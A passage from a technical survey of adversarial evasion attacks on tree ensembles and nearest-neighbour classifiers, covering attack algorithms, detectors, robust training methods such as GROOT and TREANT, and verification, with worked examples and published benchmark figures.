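Exact solvers are too slow for routine tests of large ensembles. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh measured 52 minutes per input for the mixed-integer program on 300 boosted trees trained on Higgs boson data (*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, 2020). At that speed, 500 test inputs take 18 days. Training against attacks needs many more evading inputs. Kantchelian and colleagues generated more than 11 million altered digits to harden one ensemble. The exact program averaged 29 seconds per input for 1,000 trees on the same two digit classes, so it would have needed ten years to generate that many. Faster attacks give up the guarantee that no closer evading input exists.

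### Searching through the leaves

Papernot and co-authors (2016) attack a single tree by starting at the leaf the input reaches and climbing towards the root until a neighbouring branch contains a leaf with a different label. They then change the features tested on the path to that leaf. This leaf is close in the tree, but another leaf with a different label may be closer to the input. In tree A of the earlier example, an input at (0.55, 0.4) reaches the malicious leaf A2. The search climbs one step and finds the benign leaf A3, which requires raising x₂ by 0.25, although lowering x₁ by just over 0.05 would reach the benign leaf A1. The shortcut saves little computation on a single tree, because one pass through the tree is enough to find the nearest such leaf exactly.

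Kantchelian and colleagues' fast attack on tree ensembles changes one feature at a time. At each step, it makes the change that lowers a malicious input's score most, until the label flips. Testing every possible change separately would be slow, because 1,000 trees of depth 4 contain up to 15,000 thresholds, and each test needs a prediction from every tree.

Symbolic prediction finds the best change in one pass through each tree. At every test, it follows only the branches that the input could reach if at most one feature changed, and it records that feature and the values that would reach each branch. In the two-tree example, the input (0.8, 0.4) reaches leaves A2 and B2 and scores 3.5. The pass finds three other leaves that the input could reach by changing one feature.

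| Leaf | Change needed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | x₁ below 0.5 | −4 |
| A3 | x₂ at least 0.65 | −3 |
| B1 | x₁ below 0.7 | −2.5 |

The attack adds up the effects of a single new value across the trees. Lowering x₁ below 0.5 reaches both A1 and B1, so the score falls by 6.5, to −3, and the attack ends after one change. For a model with N nodes, a step takes on the order of N log N time, whereas trying each new value separately takes roughly N times the number of trees.

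This attack tries only to keep the number of changed features (L0) small. It can change more features than necessary, because the best first change may not belong to the smallest set of changes that evades the ensemble. Kantchelian and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. On their hardened ensemble, the exact solver had not finished after a day, so they gave it the fast attack's answer as a starting point and reported the best solution it found within an hour.

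### Changing one leaf at a time

Zhang and colleagues' leaf-tuple attack starts from an input that already evades the ensemble and moves it closer to the original. A leaf tuple is a combination of overlapping leaves, one from each tree. Each move replaces one tree's leaf in the tuple and keeps the others.

Suppose the attack on (0.8, 0.4) starts with leaves A1 and B1, which give a score of −3. The closest point in their overlap is (0.5, 0.4), at an L2 distance of 0.3.

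1. Find the trees whose leaves stop the input from getting closer. A1 keeps x₁ below 0.5, while B1 would allow anything below 0.7, so only tree A is in the way.
2. List the other leaves of tree A that overlap B1. These are A2 and A3.
3. Update the score for each. A2 would raise it to 1, which is malicious, so the attack rejects that leaf. A3 would raise it to −2, which is still benign.
4. Calculate the new distance. The closest point in the overlap of A3 and B1 is (0.7, 0.65), at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.27, so the attack accepts the move.

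From there, switching to A2 or B2 would make the input malicious again, and returning to A1 would increase the distance, so the attack stops. In this case, it has found the exact minimum distance.

The first step avoids most of the computation in a large ensemble. On all ten MNIST digits, each move required comparing about 368 leaf tuples on average, which takes roughly as long as one ordinary prediction. The attack made about 159 moves per input. Zhang and colleagues also tried changing one feature at a time, which was slightly faster but roughly doubled the average L2 distance, from 0.108 to 0.229. Trying every leaf of every tree reduced the distance to 0.081 but took over 20 times as long.

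When no single leaf replacement helps, some combinations of replacements cannot help either. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each of several replacements would bring the input closer to the original on its own, combining them cannot give a closer evading input. If the combination left the input benign, the replacement that raises the score least would also leave it benign by itself, and the attack would already have made it.

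Reaching a better answer may still require switching to leaves that do not help individually. On the Higgs data, the attack's final tuple differed from the exact solution in a median of 23 of the 300 trees. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attack could have reached the exact minimum for half the inputs if each move could change up to eight trees. To reduce the chance of getting stuck, the full version starts from 20 random evading inputs and makes small random changes when it runs out of useful moves.

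### Attacks that see only labels

The leaf-tuple attack requires knowledge of every tree. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) shows how to attack boosted trees using only the labels the model returns for chosen inputs. For each direction θ away from the original input, let g(θ) be the distance at which the label changes. The attacker can measure g(θ) by binary search. Small changes in direction usually change g(θ) only slightly, even though the label changes abruptly, so the attacker can estimate the slope of g and turn towards directions with a shorter distance.

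Measuring g(θ) again for every small turn takes many queries. *Sign-OPT* (2019) uses only one query to test whether a turn helps. The attacker keeps the distance fixed, turns slightly and checks the label. If the input still evades the classifier, the boundary is closer in the new direction. HopSkipJump, another label-only attack, uses 100 to 632 queries per step to estimate which way the boundary faces.

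These methods can get stuck on a tree ensemble's jagged boundary. In the two-tree example, moving left from (0.8, 0.4) reaches the boundary after 0.3. As the direction turns upwards, the distance rises to 0.39 before falling to the true minimum of 0.27. An attack that takes small steps and accepts only improvements stays at 0.3, whereas the leaf-tuple attack jumps straight to the better corner. *BOSH* (2019) addresses this by running several searches and concentrating on the most promising ones.

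Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on boosted trees, with all features scaled to between 0 and 1. These are some of the average L∞ distances.

| Dataset | Trees | Exact minimum | Leaf-tuple | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.258 | 0.256 |
| Web spam | 100 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.480 | 0.277 |
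| Digits, all ten | 200 per digit | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.195 | 0.117 |
| Higgs boson data | 300 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

Across nine datasets, the leaf-tuple attack's average perturbation was never more than 2.15 times the exact minimum. The attack took at most 0.4 seconds per input and was between 13 and 87,000 times as fast as the exact program. On random forests, it came within 8% of the minimum for L2. Sign-OPT's average perturbation on the ten digits was 14 times the minimum, and it took 3.7 seconds per input. Some of that gap arises because Sign-OPT runs without knowledge of the model, but a tester who has the model has no reason to accept the gap.

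### Reusing earlier attacks

To speed up repeated attacks, Cascioli and colleagues restrict the search to features that often changed in earlier evading inputs. The program starts with the 5% of features that changed most often and tests the restricted search on 100 inputs. If the results don't establish with 90% confidence that the search misses fewer than a quarter of the evading inputs, the program expands the set to 10%, 20%, 30% and finally 40%.

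On average, the restricted search used 17% of the features and, for 7.5% of inputs, missed an evading input that the full search found. The version that falls back on the full search did so for about a tenth of the inputs. Most ensembles had 50 trees, but the random forests had only 25 because the exact program was so slow on them.

| Method and model | Speedup, restricted search only | Speedup, with full search as a fallback |
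|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program, XGBoost | 2.3 to 10.9 times | 1.8 to 5.1 times |
| Mixed-integer program, random forest | 3.0 to 11.8 times | 1.4 to 5.8 times |
| Veritas, XGBoost | 1.4 to 15.6 times | 1.3 to 5.9 times |
| Veritas, random forest | 3.2 to 33.5 times | 1.1 to 6.4 times |

The method brought no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features. The restriction can increase the distances that the exact program finds, but it hardly affected those from Veritas, which is not designed to minimise them.

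Cascioli and colleagues also found that Veritas was 25 to 60 times as fast as the leaf-tuple attack, with the same success rate. On the digits, 10,000 attacks took 0.8 minutes with Veritas and 48 with the leaf-tuple attack. However, Veritas had a fixed distance budget and could stop at any evading input within it, while the leaf-tuple attack is designed to keep reducing the distance. Veritas is therefore the better choice for measuring robust accuracy at a chosen budget, but the comparison doesn't show which attack is better for estimating the robustness radius.

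### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the robustness radius, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no evading input exists nearby. A fast verifier adds a lower bound. For the ten digits, Zhang and colleagues' attack and the tree-merging verifier together put the average radius between 0.011 and 0.029 in about 10 seconds per image. Computing the exact value, 0.014, took over six minutes per image.

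Weak attacks can also distort comparisons between models. On the digits 2 and 6, robust training raised the exact average distance from 0.065 to 0.313. The Sign-OPT estimate rose only from 0.480 to 0.588, which made the defence look far less useful than it was.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) compares attacks on models that detect phishing and network intrusions. ZOO, which estimates the slope of a model's score from small differences in that score, largely failed against XGBoost because most small changes to an input leave a tree ensemble's score exactly the same. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, worked well. Retraining XGBoost on Square Attack's inputs lowered its measured robustness to ZOO from 0.977 to 0.928, apparently because the retrained model's score was smoother, which made the slope easier to estimate. A tester who used only ZOO would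 have concluded that the retraining had weakened the model.

Random search is not reliable on every dataset either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a random search called Cube found evading inputs at an average distance of 0.056 on the ten digits, which was better than both label-only attacks. On the breast cancer data its average was 0.530, more than twice the exact minimum and much worse than either label-only attack.

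An attack's success rate should also be compared with that of random noise of the same size. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes this comparison on network traffic from connected devices. With an L∞ budget of 0.5 on standardised features, an optimised attack evaded XGBoost for 64.7% of inputs, and noise did so for 26.1%. The difference was largest, at 52 percentage points, with a budget of 0.1. The attack could change every feature freely, so some of the evading inputs may not be traffic that anyone could send.

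### Detecting unusual combinations of leaves

Evading inputs may be detectable from the combination of leaves they reach. An ensemble has far more possible leaf combinations than training examples. For example, a model of California house prices with only eight trees of depth at most 5 has 385,214 possible combinations, but the dataset has about 20,600 examples. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) propose in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* that small, carefully chosen changes push inputs into combinations that ordinary data rarely reach.

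Their detector stores the leaf combinations of correctly classified training examples. When a new input arrives, it finds the stored example with the same predicted label whose leaves match best:

OC-score(x) = minimum over stored examples of the number of trees in which the leaves differ.

If an input labelled benign differs from every stored benign example in at least 20 of 50 trees, its OC-score is at least 20. The system can refuse to classify inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. The method works with an existing ensemble and does not require training another model.

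Devos and colleagues tested the detection method on eight datasets with boosted trees, random forests and robustly trained forests. They used Veritas to generate the closest evading inputs, and others with budgets of two and five times the median distance. They report that the method detected evading inputs better than four alternatives, including two general anomaly detectors and a test based on the ensemble's uncertainty. Uncertainty is a poor signal for the larger changes because the ensemble can give a wrong answer with very high confidence.

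Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani later tested OC-score on four intrusion-detection datasets in *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, using equal numbers of evading and ordinary samples. Its accuracy was 97% and 98% on two datasets but only 50% and 56% on the other two, where the area under its detection curve was 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

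Their own detector, Iceman, achieved at least 98% on all four and was 5 to 115 times as fast. Before deployment, it uses the verifier VoTE to map regions near known examples where a change within the budget causes an error. Once deployed, it flags inputs that fall in or near those regions. The mapping took 33 to 155 minutes. The test favoured Iceman in one respect, because VoTE and Veritas generated the simulated attacks with the same budgets Iceman had used to map its regions.

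An attacker who knows about OC-score can evade it by copying a stored leaf combination. One of the attacks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison moves an input into the same leaves as a training example of the other class. If the detector has stored that example, the OC-score is zero. The change is usually larger than the minimum needed for evasion, by an amount that depends on the data. On forest-cover data, the average L∞ distance was 0.086, about three times the exact minimum of 0.028. On the ten digits it was 0.983, almost the full range of a pixel, against a minimum of 0.014.

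## Can trees and tree ensembles be trained to resist evasion?

Ordinary training does not favour decision trees whose thresholds are far from the data. Andriushchenko and Hein found in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that ordinary boosted trees trained on MNIST digits, where more than 80% of pixels are either 0 or 1, often put thresholds very close to those values. An attacker can cross a threshold of 0.02 by changing a pixel from 0 to 0.02. When Andriushchenko and Hein trained an ensemble to withstand changes of up to 0.3, almost all its thresholds fell between 0.3 and 0.7, so changes within that limit could not move a pixel of 0 or 1 across them.

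### Adding evading inputs at every round

Boosting adds one tree at a time, so a trainer can attack the unfinished ensemble before fitting each new tree. Kantchelian and colleagues call this adversarial boosting. They applied it to handwritten 2s and 6s, repeating these steps 1,000 times:

1. For each of the 11,876 training images, use the fast attack that changes one feature at a time to alter at most 28 pixels and lower the score of the correct label as far as possible.
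2. Add the altered images to the originals, with their correct labels.
3. Fit the next tree to the combined set, then discard the altered images.

They chose 28 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, because changing so few of the 784 pixels cannot make a 2 look like a 6. The trees needed up to six levels instead of four to reach an acceptable error rate. The final ensemble mislabelled 0.20% of the test images, compared with 0.25% for ordinary boosting, a difference of one image in 1,990.

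The training attacks limited the number of changed pixels (L0), and robustness improved under that distance, but under L1, L2 and L∞ the new ensemble was easier to evade than the ordinary one. The choice of training attack partly explains this. When Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees on L∞ attacks instead, robust accuracy on the same two digits at a budget of 0.3 rose from 10.4% to 84.9%.

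In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) suggest another reason. Each tree learns only from attacks on the trees before it and never changes afterwards, so the fragile first trees stay in the final ensemble. In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019) add that adversarial boosting minimises the average loss over original and altered examples, which gives no guarantee against the worst attack.

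### Scoring a split at its worst

Chen and colleagues account for the attacker when choosing each split. An attacker with budget ε can move any example whose feature value lies between η − ε and η + ε to either side of a threshold η. They call these examples the ambiguity set. Robust splitting chooses the feature and threshold that score best when the attacker divides this set in whatever way makes the split least useful.

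A common score for a split is Gini impurity. If a share p of the examples on one side are malicious, the impurity of that side is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². It is 0 when all the examples on that side belong to one class and 0.5 when the classes are evenly mixed. The split's score is the average impurity of the two sides, weighted by the number of examples on each, and lower is better.

Suppose a node holds five malicious and five benign examples, and ε = 0.1. Feature x₁ is 0.52 for every malicious example and 0.48 for every benign one. Feature x₂ is 0.8 for four of the malicious examples and 0.2 for the fifth and all the benign ones. The threshold is 0.5 for both features.

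| | Split on x₁ | Split on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the examples to the threshold | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Correct labels without an attack | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct labels under attack | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Impurity without an attack | 0 | 0.17 |
| Worst impurity under attack | 0.5 | 0.17 |

Ordinary training splits on x₁, which separates the classes perfectly. Robust splitting uses x₂ instead, because the attacker can move all ten examples across the x₁ threshold but none across the x₂ threshold.

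Finding the worst division can take a long time, since 20 ambiguous examples can be divided in about a million ways. For single trees, Chen and colleagues' program looks for moves that bring the mix of classes on the two sides closer together, because a split is least informative when both mixes are the same. Boosting systems instead score a split by how much it lowers the loss. They have to calculate this score very often, so the program checks only four cases: the attacker moves nothing, sends every ambiguous example left, sends every one right, or makes them all switch sides. It keeps the worst of the four scores.

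They added this procedure to XGBoost. On the digits 2 and 6, the exact average distance to an evading input rose about fivefold, while accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. Results on other datasets were more mixed.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Average L∞ distance, ordinary | Average L∞ distance, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
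| Diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| RNA sequences | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |

The gains in accuracy on the first two datasets amount to two test examples each. The loss on the RNA data is real, because that test set has more than 270,000 examples, and the distance there increased by only 0.02. Some of the robust ensembles also had deeper trees than the ordinary ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the splitting rule.

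### A guarantee for boosted trees

Checking four cases can miss the worst one, so robust splitting gives no guarantee about the finished ensemble. Andriushchenko and Hein begin with a simpler model, an ensemble of decision stumps (trees with a single test), for which they can calculate the worst case exactly. Each stump depends on one feature, and an L∞ attacker can change every feature independently, so the lowest possible score is the sum of each feature's lowest contribution. To find that contribution, they sort the feature's thresholds and check every interval the attacker can reach.

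Suppose the attacker wants to send the input (0.5, 0.5), the budget is 0.2, and the ensemble consists of three stumps:

- +1 if x₁ is at least 0.4, and −1 otherwise
- +0.5 if x₁ is below 0.6, and −0.5 otherwise
- +1 if x₂ is at least 0.2, and −1 otherwise

The original score is 2.5, so the input is classified as malicious. The attacker can move x₁ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The first two stumps together contribute −0.5 when x₁ is below 0.4, 1.5 when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.5 from 0.6 upwards, so the attacker does best by moving x₁ below 0.4. The third stump contributes 1 whatever allowed change the attacker makes to x₂. The lowest possible total is therefore −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and the input is still classified as malicious.

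Deeper trees combine several features, which makes the exact minimum NP-hard to find. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore take the lowest value the attacker can reach in each tree and add these values, as the simplest tree verifiers do. In the stump example, this sum is −1 − 0.5 + 1 = −0.5. It doesn't prove the input safe, because reaching it would require x₁ to be below 0.4 and above 0.6 at the same time. But the true score is never lower than the sum, so the loss computed from the sum is an upper bound on the true loss under attack.

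Training fits each new tree to reduce this upper bound and prunes any branches that would raise it, so every tree lowers the bound on the training loss. In the worst case, the running time grows as n² for n examples, compared with n log n for ordinary XGBoost.

The experiments compared robust accuracy on eight two-class tasks, using a mixed-integer program to measure it exactly. These are some of the results for boosted trees.

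| Dataset | Budget ε | Ordinary | Adversarial boosting | Robust splitting | Upper-bound training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 19.0% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 62.4% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 78.7% |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 10.4% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| Traffic signs, 30 against 70 | 8/255 | 68.6% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.1% |

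Upper-bound training ranked first on all eight tasks, though it usually lowered ordinary accuracy somewhat. On the diabetes data, for example, ordinary accuracy fell from 77.3% to 72.7%.

Training with the bound also made the bound more accurate. For the ordinary ensemble that distinguishes 2s from 6s, this quick sum proved none of the test images safe, although 10.4% were. For the ensemble trained with the bound, it proved 95.9% safe, when 96.2% were. A designer who uses this method can therefore verify the result without the slow exact program.

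On all ten digits with the same budget of 0.3, the method guaranteed correct labels for 87.5% of test images. The best neural network with a guarantee in the 2019 comparison reached 92.0%.

### Attackers with rules and a budget

An L∞ budget suits pixels better than the entries in a loan application. In TREANT, the designer instead describes the attacker with a list of rules. Each rule specifies a feature, the values it applies to, the size of the allowed change and how much of the attacker's budget the change uses. The attacker can combine rules until the budget runs out. For one set of census records, giving one's occupation as "other service" uses 1 unit of the budget, adding up to $2,000 to capital gains uses 50, and adding up to four hours to the working week uses 100.

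TREANT also replaces the four-case shortcut with an optimisation problem. For each possible feature and threshold, it chooses the two leaf values that minimise the loss, assuming that every ambiguous example goes to whichever leaf predicts it worse. If the loss is convex, the problem is convex too, and TREANT does not have to list the ways of dividing the examples.

A split that is optimal when the program makes it can become poor later, because the attacker responds to the finished tree. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with seven examples whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first split sends the examples with negative targets left and those with target 2 right, and the attacker can send the example with target 0 either way. The best leaf values are −1.5 on the left and 1.6 on the right. The attacker sends the example with target 0 right, because its squared error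 is 1.6² = 2.56 there and 1.5² = 2.25 on the left. The total loss under attack is 3.7.

Training now splits the right-hand leaf again, and the 0 ends up in a new leaf with one of the 2s. That leaf would normally get the value 1, the average of the two. The error of the 0 on the right would then fall to 1, so the attacker would leave it on the left, and the total loss would rise to 3.75. TREANT avoids this by requiring that the 0 have an error of at least 2.25 on the right. The new leaf therefore gets the value 1.5, and the total loss falls to 3. Growing the tree this way never gives the attacker a reason to change plans, a property Calzavara and colleagues call attack invariance.

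TREANT was tested in a random forest on three datasets, using the area under the ROC curve as the measure. This is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results when the training and test attackers both had the largest budget.

| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Robust splitting | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
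| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

Adversarial boosting beat robust splitting in Calzavara and colleagues' experiments but lost to it on six of Andriushchenko and Hein's eight tasks. Calzavara and colleagues attribute their result to the four-case shortcut and the lack of attack invariance. But the two studies also trained adversarial boosting against very different attacks. Calzavara and colleagues searched exhaustively for the most harmful change, while Andriushchenko and Hein used ten steps of random search.

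TREANT's lead is hard to interpret because the rival methods used boosting. In the same study, ordinary random forests generally withstood the attacks better than ordinary boosted trees, so some of TREANT's advantage may come from using a forest instead of boosting.

### Finding the worst case with a formula

TREANT runs a numerical solver for every possible split and searches through the attacker's options. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, found that this is unnecessary with Gini impurity, because a formula gives the worst division of the ambiguous examples. They called their program GROOT.

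The formula is simplest when only malicious examples can move. The attacker does most harm by making the share of malicious examples that go left equal to the share of benign examples that do. Suppose 6 of 8 benign examples go left. Of 8 malicious examples, 2 are certain to go left, 1 is certain to go right and 5 are ambiguous. The attacker sends 4 of the ambiguous ones left, so that 6 of the 8 malicious examples go left too. Both sides are then half malicious, and the split does nothing to separate the classes. If there are too few ambiguous examples to equalise the shares, the attacker gets as close as possible.

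The formula takes the same time however many examples are ambiguous, so GROOT's running time grows as n log n, like that of ordinary tree training. The designer can set a separate limit for each feature and direction, such as letting a count rise but not fall. Another setting, the share of attackers expected to disguise their inputs, balances robustness against ordinary accuracy. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2021), Yizheng Chen and others developed the idea of separate limits further for security data, basing them on how difficult or expensive each change would be for an attacker.

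Vos and Verwer trained single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets and attacked them with an L∞ budget of 0.1. Robust accuracy averaged 56% for ordinary trees, 75% for trees trained with robust splitting and 77% for trees trained with either GROOT or TREANT. GROOT was about 100 times as fast as TREANT.

Impurity only approximates the errors an attacker can cause. In the earlier ten-example split on x₁, impurity is highest when the attacker mixes the classes, but the classifier makes the most errors when all ten examples switch sides. Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, therefore choose splits by how many training examples an attacker could cause to be misclassified. Their method runs in n log n time. They combine the trees using a version of AdaBoost, an early boosting algorithm, and analyse how the training converges.

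### The best possible robust tree

All these programs are greedy, meaning they choose one split at a time and never reconsider it. This can fail completely. Suppose an input is malicious when exactly one of two features is high. Neither feature helps alone, so a greedy program finds no worthwhile first split, although a tree of depth 2 classifies the data perfectly. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, show that GROOT and TREANT fail on such data. They propose ROCT, a set of methods that search over whole trees.

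For a single tree, the attacker's part of robust training is trivial, because an example is vulnerable if the attacker can move it into a leaf with the wrong label. The learner can therefore search directly for the tree with the fewest vulnerable examples, which is a single optimisation problem rather than one nested inside another.

ROCT expresses tree training as a mixed-integer linear program or as a satisfiability problem. Some variables choose a feature and threshold for each node and a label for each leaf. For every example and node, two more variables record whether the example can go left and whether it can go right, and both can be true. The solver must count an error whenever the example can reach a leaf with the wrong label.

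Vos and Verwer compared six versions of ROCT with GROOT and TREANT on eight datasets, allowing 30 minutes per run. The best version, which started from GROOT's tree and improved it, averaged 73.5% robust accuracy. The other seven methods averaged between 69.2% and 72.9%. On the training data, GROOT's trees were usually within 5% of the proven optimum, so greedy training seems to lose little in practice. However, for most datasets the solvers could prove optimality only for trees up to depth 2. Vos and Verwer recommend ROCT for datasets with up to a few thousand examples and tens of features.

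### A ceiling on robust accuracy

If a malicious and a benign example are so close that an attacker could change both into the same input, no classifier can get both right under attack. Vos and Verwer use this limit to calculate the highest robust accuracy possible on a dataset.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the examples have one feature. The malicious ones are at 0.30 and 0.50, and the benign ones at 0.45, 0.62 and 0.90. Two examples of opposite class conflict if they are at most 0.2 apart. The program pairs up as many conflicting examples as it can, using each only once. Here it can form two pairs, 0.30 with 0.45 and 0.50 with 0.62. Each pair costs at least one error, so no classifier can get more than three of the five right under attack. A threshold at 0.46 achieves this. In general, a theorem by König guarantees that some classifier reaches the ceiling on the given examples, though a small tree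 may not be able to. (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri had already used such a matching to prune the training data of nearest-neighbour classifiers.)

Earlier comparisons used arbitrary budgets, and the ceiling shows why this is a problem. With a budget of 0.1 on a set of blood-donor records, no classifier can do better than always predicting the more common class. In the GROOT experiments, ordinary trees, robust splitting and GROOT all scored 76.9% on these records at that budget. Vos and Verwer first attributed the tie to features whose values lie far apart. The ceiling suggests a simpler explanation, that the attack left no room for a better method to score higher. Vos and Verwer now recommend choosing budgets for which the ceiling lies between the accuracy of always predicting the more common class and 100%.

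### Accuracy, robustness and time on the same data

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared eight methods on six datasets. They set each dataset's budget, the size of change allowed, by attacking ordinary random forests to find the change that would overturn about 10% of their correct predictions. They then tuned every method for both ordinary and robust accuracy. The table gives median results for online payment fraud (budget 0.00015 of each feature's range) and a small set of radar signals (budget 0.04).

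| Method | Fraud: accuracy | Fraud: robust accuracy | Fraud: training time | Radar: accuracy | Radar: robust accuracy | Radar: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77% | 10% | 0.32 s | 92% | 83% | 0.15 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s | 85% | 80% | 0.19 s |
| Robust splitting, boosted | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s | 91% | 80% | 0.29 s |
| Robust splitting, forest | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s | 94% | 88% | 0.28 s |
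| GROOT forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s | 94% | 92% | 0.53 s |
| Robust boosted stumps | 78% | 78% | 47 min | 92% | 90% | 36 s |
| TREANT forest | too slow | too slow | too slow | 91% | 88% | 48 min |

GROOT and the forest with robust splitting gain the most robustness for the time they take to train. Andriushchenko and Hein's stumps are about as robust but take far longer to train. The radar test set has only about 70 examples, so a difference of two percentage points there amounts to one or two examples.

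The fraud results should be read with more caution. The budget was meant to overturn about 10% of an ordinary forest's correct labels, but it overturned 87% for the forest in the table. The stumps' accuracy and robust accuracy are equal, but this would also be true of a model that always gives the same answer. Gerlach and colleagues warn that models can look robust by favouring the more common class, and suspect that some of their boosted trees did so on this dataset.

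On census, German credit and wine data, ordinary forests came within two percentage points of the best method's robust accuracy. This may be partly because the tuning already favoured robust settings, such as a suitable tree depth. A designer could try tuning an ordinary forest this way first, since it needs no special training program.

Results from different papers are much harder to combine. For the diabetes data, Chen and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.2, Vos and Verwer tested with 0.1, and Andriushchenko and Hein tested with 0.05. Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees reached 64.3% robust accuracy, while GROOT's single trees reached 72.7% under twice the budget. A larger budget cannot raise robust accuracy, so the gap must come from differences in the models, the test examples or how the data was prepared.

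### Ensembles that are easy to verify

Gerlach and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times as long to verify the GROOT and robust-splitting forests as to train them. They could usually verify boosted ensembles about ten times as fast as forests. Tuning a robust model requires verifying every candidate, so slow verification limits how many settings a designer can try.

Calzavara and co-authors constrain training to make ensembles easier to verify, in work that includes *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024). If two trees test the same feature, their thresholds must be more than 2ε apart. An L∞ attacker can move a feature only within an interval of length 2ε, so each feature can affect at most one tree. The attacker can therefore push each tree to its worst reachable leaf independently of the others. This makes the sum of the trees' lowest reachable values the ensemble's exact minimum under attack,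 whereas for an ordinary ensemble it is only a lower bound. A verifier can compute this sum in polynomial time.

Verification is harder under other distances because the attacker has to divide one budget among the trees. If each tree has one vote, the attacker flips trees in order, starting with those that need the smallest changes. In a boosted ensemble, the trees contribute different amounts, so choosing which to flip becomes a knapsack problem like the one Dalvi and colleagues' spammer faces, and verification remains NP-hard.

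The spacing rule also restricts what the ensemble can learn. With features between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, at most five trees can test the same feature. Large ensembles therefore need many features or a small ε.

### Retraining phishing and intrusion detectors

Recent security studies mostly use the simpler method of retraining on attacked examples. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* enlarges the training set by 25% with inputs altered by Square Attack, a random search. For XGBoost, this raised an index of robustness to the same attack from 0.184 to 0.340 and lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by only 0.001. Even so, accuracy under attack was 32% at a budget of 0.167 and 7% at 0.3. A random forest on phishing data became less robust at moderate budgets, apparently because the training attacks, with a budget of 0.3, were too strong for it.

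*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tests network intrusion detectors against attacks built on other models. Its robustness index averaged 0.68 for ordinary models, 0.74 for ordinary ensembles and 0.80 for models retrained on attacked examples. An ensemble of retrained LightGBM models did best. These scores are weak evidence of worst-case robustness, because an attacker who knows the detector could search it directly and would probably succeed more often.

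A defender may also be able to switch models after an attack. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies the many trees that fit the same data almost equally well. It uses the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues to attack the best tree, then tests the evading inputs on the others. Trees that differed more from the attacked one tended to label more of these inputs correctly, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of six datasets. Switching to such a tree would stop many of the existing evading inputs, but an attacker who learns about the replacement can compute new ones.

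## How are nearest-neighbour classifiers evaded, and when are they robust?

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights or thresholds to adjust, so its robustness depends on its training examples, the distance it uses and k, the number of neighbours that vote. For k = 1 and straight-line distance, the points closer to a training example xⱼ than to any other training example form its Voronoi cell. The cell is convex because it consists of the points on xⱼ's side of every bisector, the hyperplane halfway between xⱼ and another example. The decision boundary is made up of the flat walls between cells of opposite classes, and each wall lies on a bisector.

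The obvious attack moves the input in a straight line towards a training example of the other class until the label flips. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows that the change this attack finds can be arbitrarily larger than the smallest change that flips the label. This is true even for k = 1 when the attacker tries every such example, a case in which *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) describes the attack as optimal.

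Suppose the attacker wants to send the input (0, 0). The training set has malicious examples at (0, 3) and (2, −1) and benign ones at (2, 3) and (−6, 0). An input is closer to (2, 3) than to (0, 3) if its first feature is above 1, and closer to (2, 3) than to (2, −1) if its second feature is above 1. An attacker who moves the input straight towards (2, 3) reaches the region where both conditions hold at (1, 1.5), a distance of 1.80. The closest point of that region is its corner, (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41.

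### One quadratic program per training example

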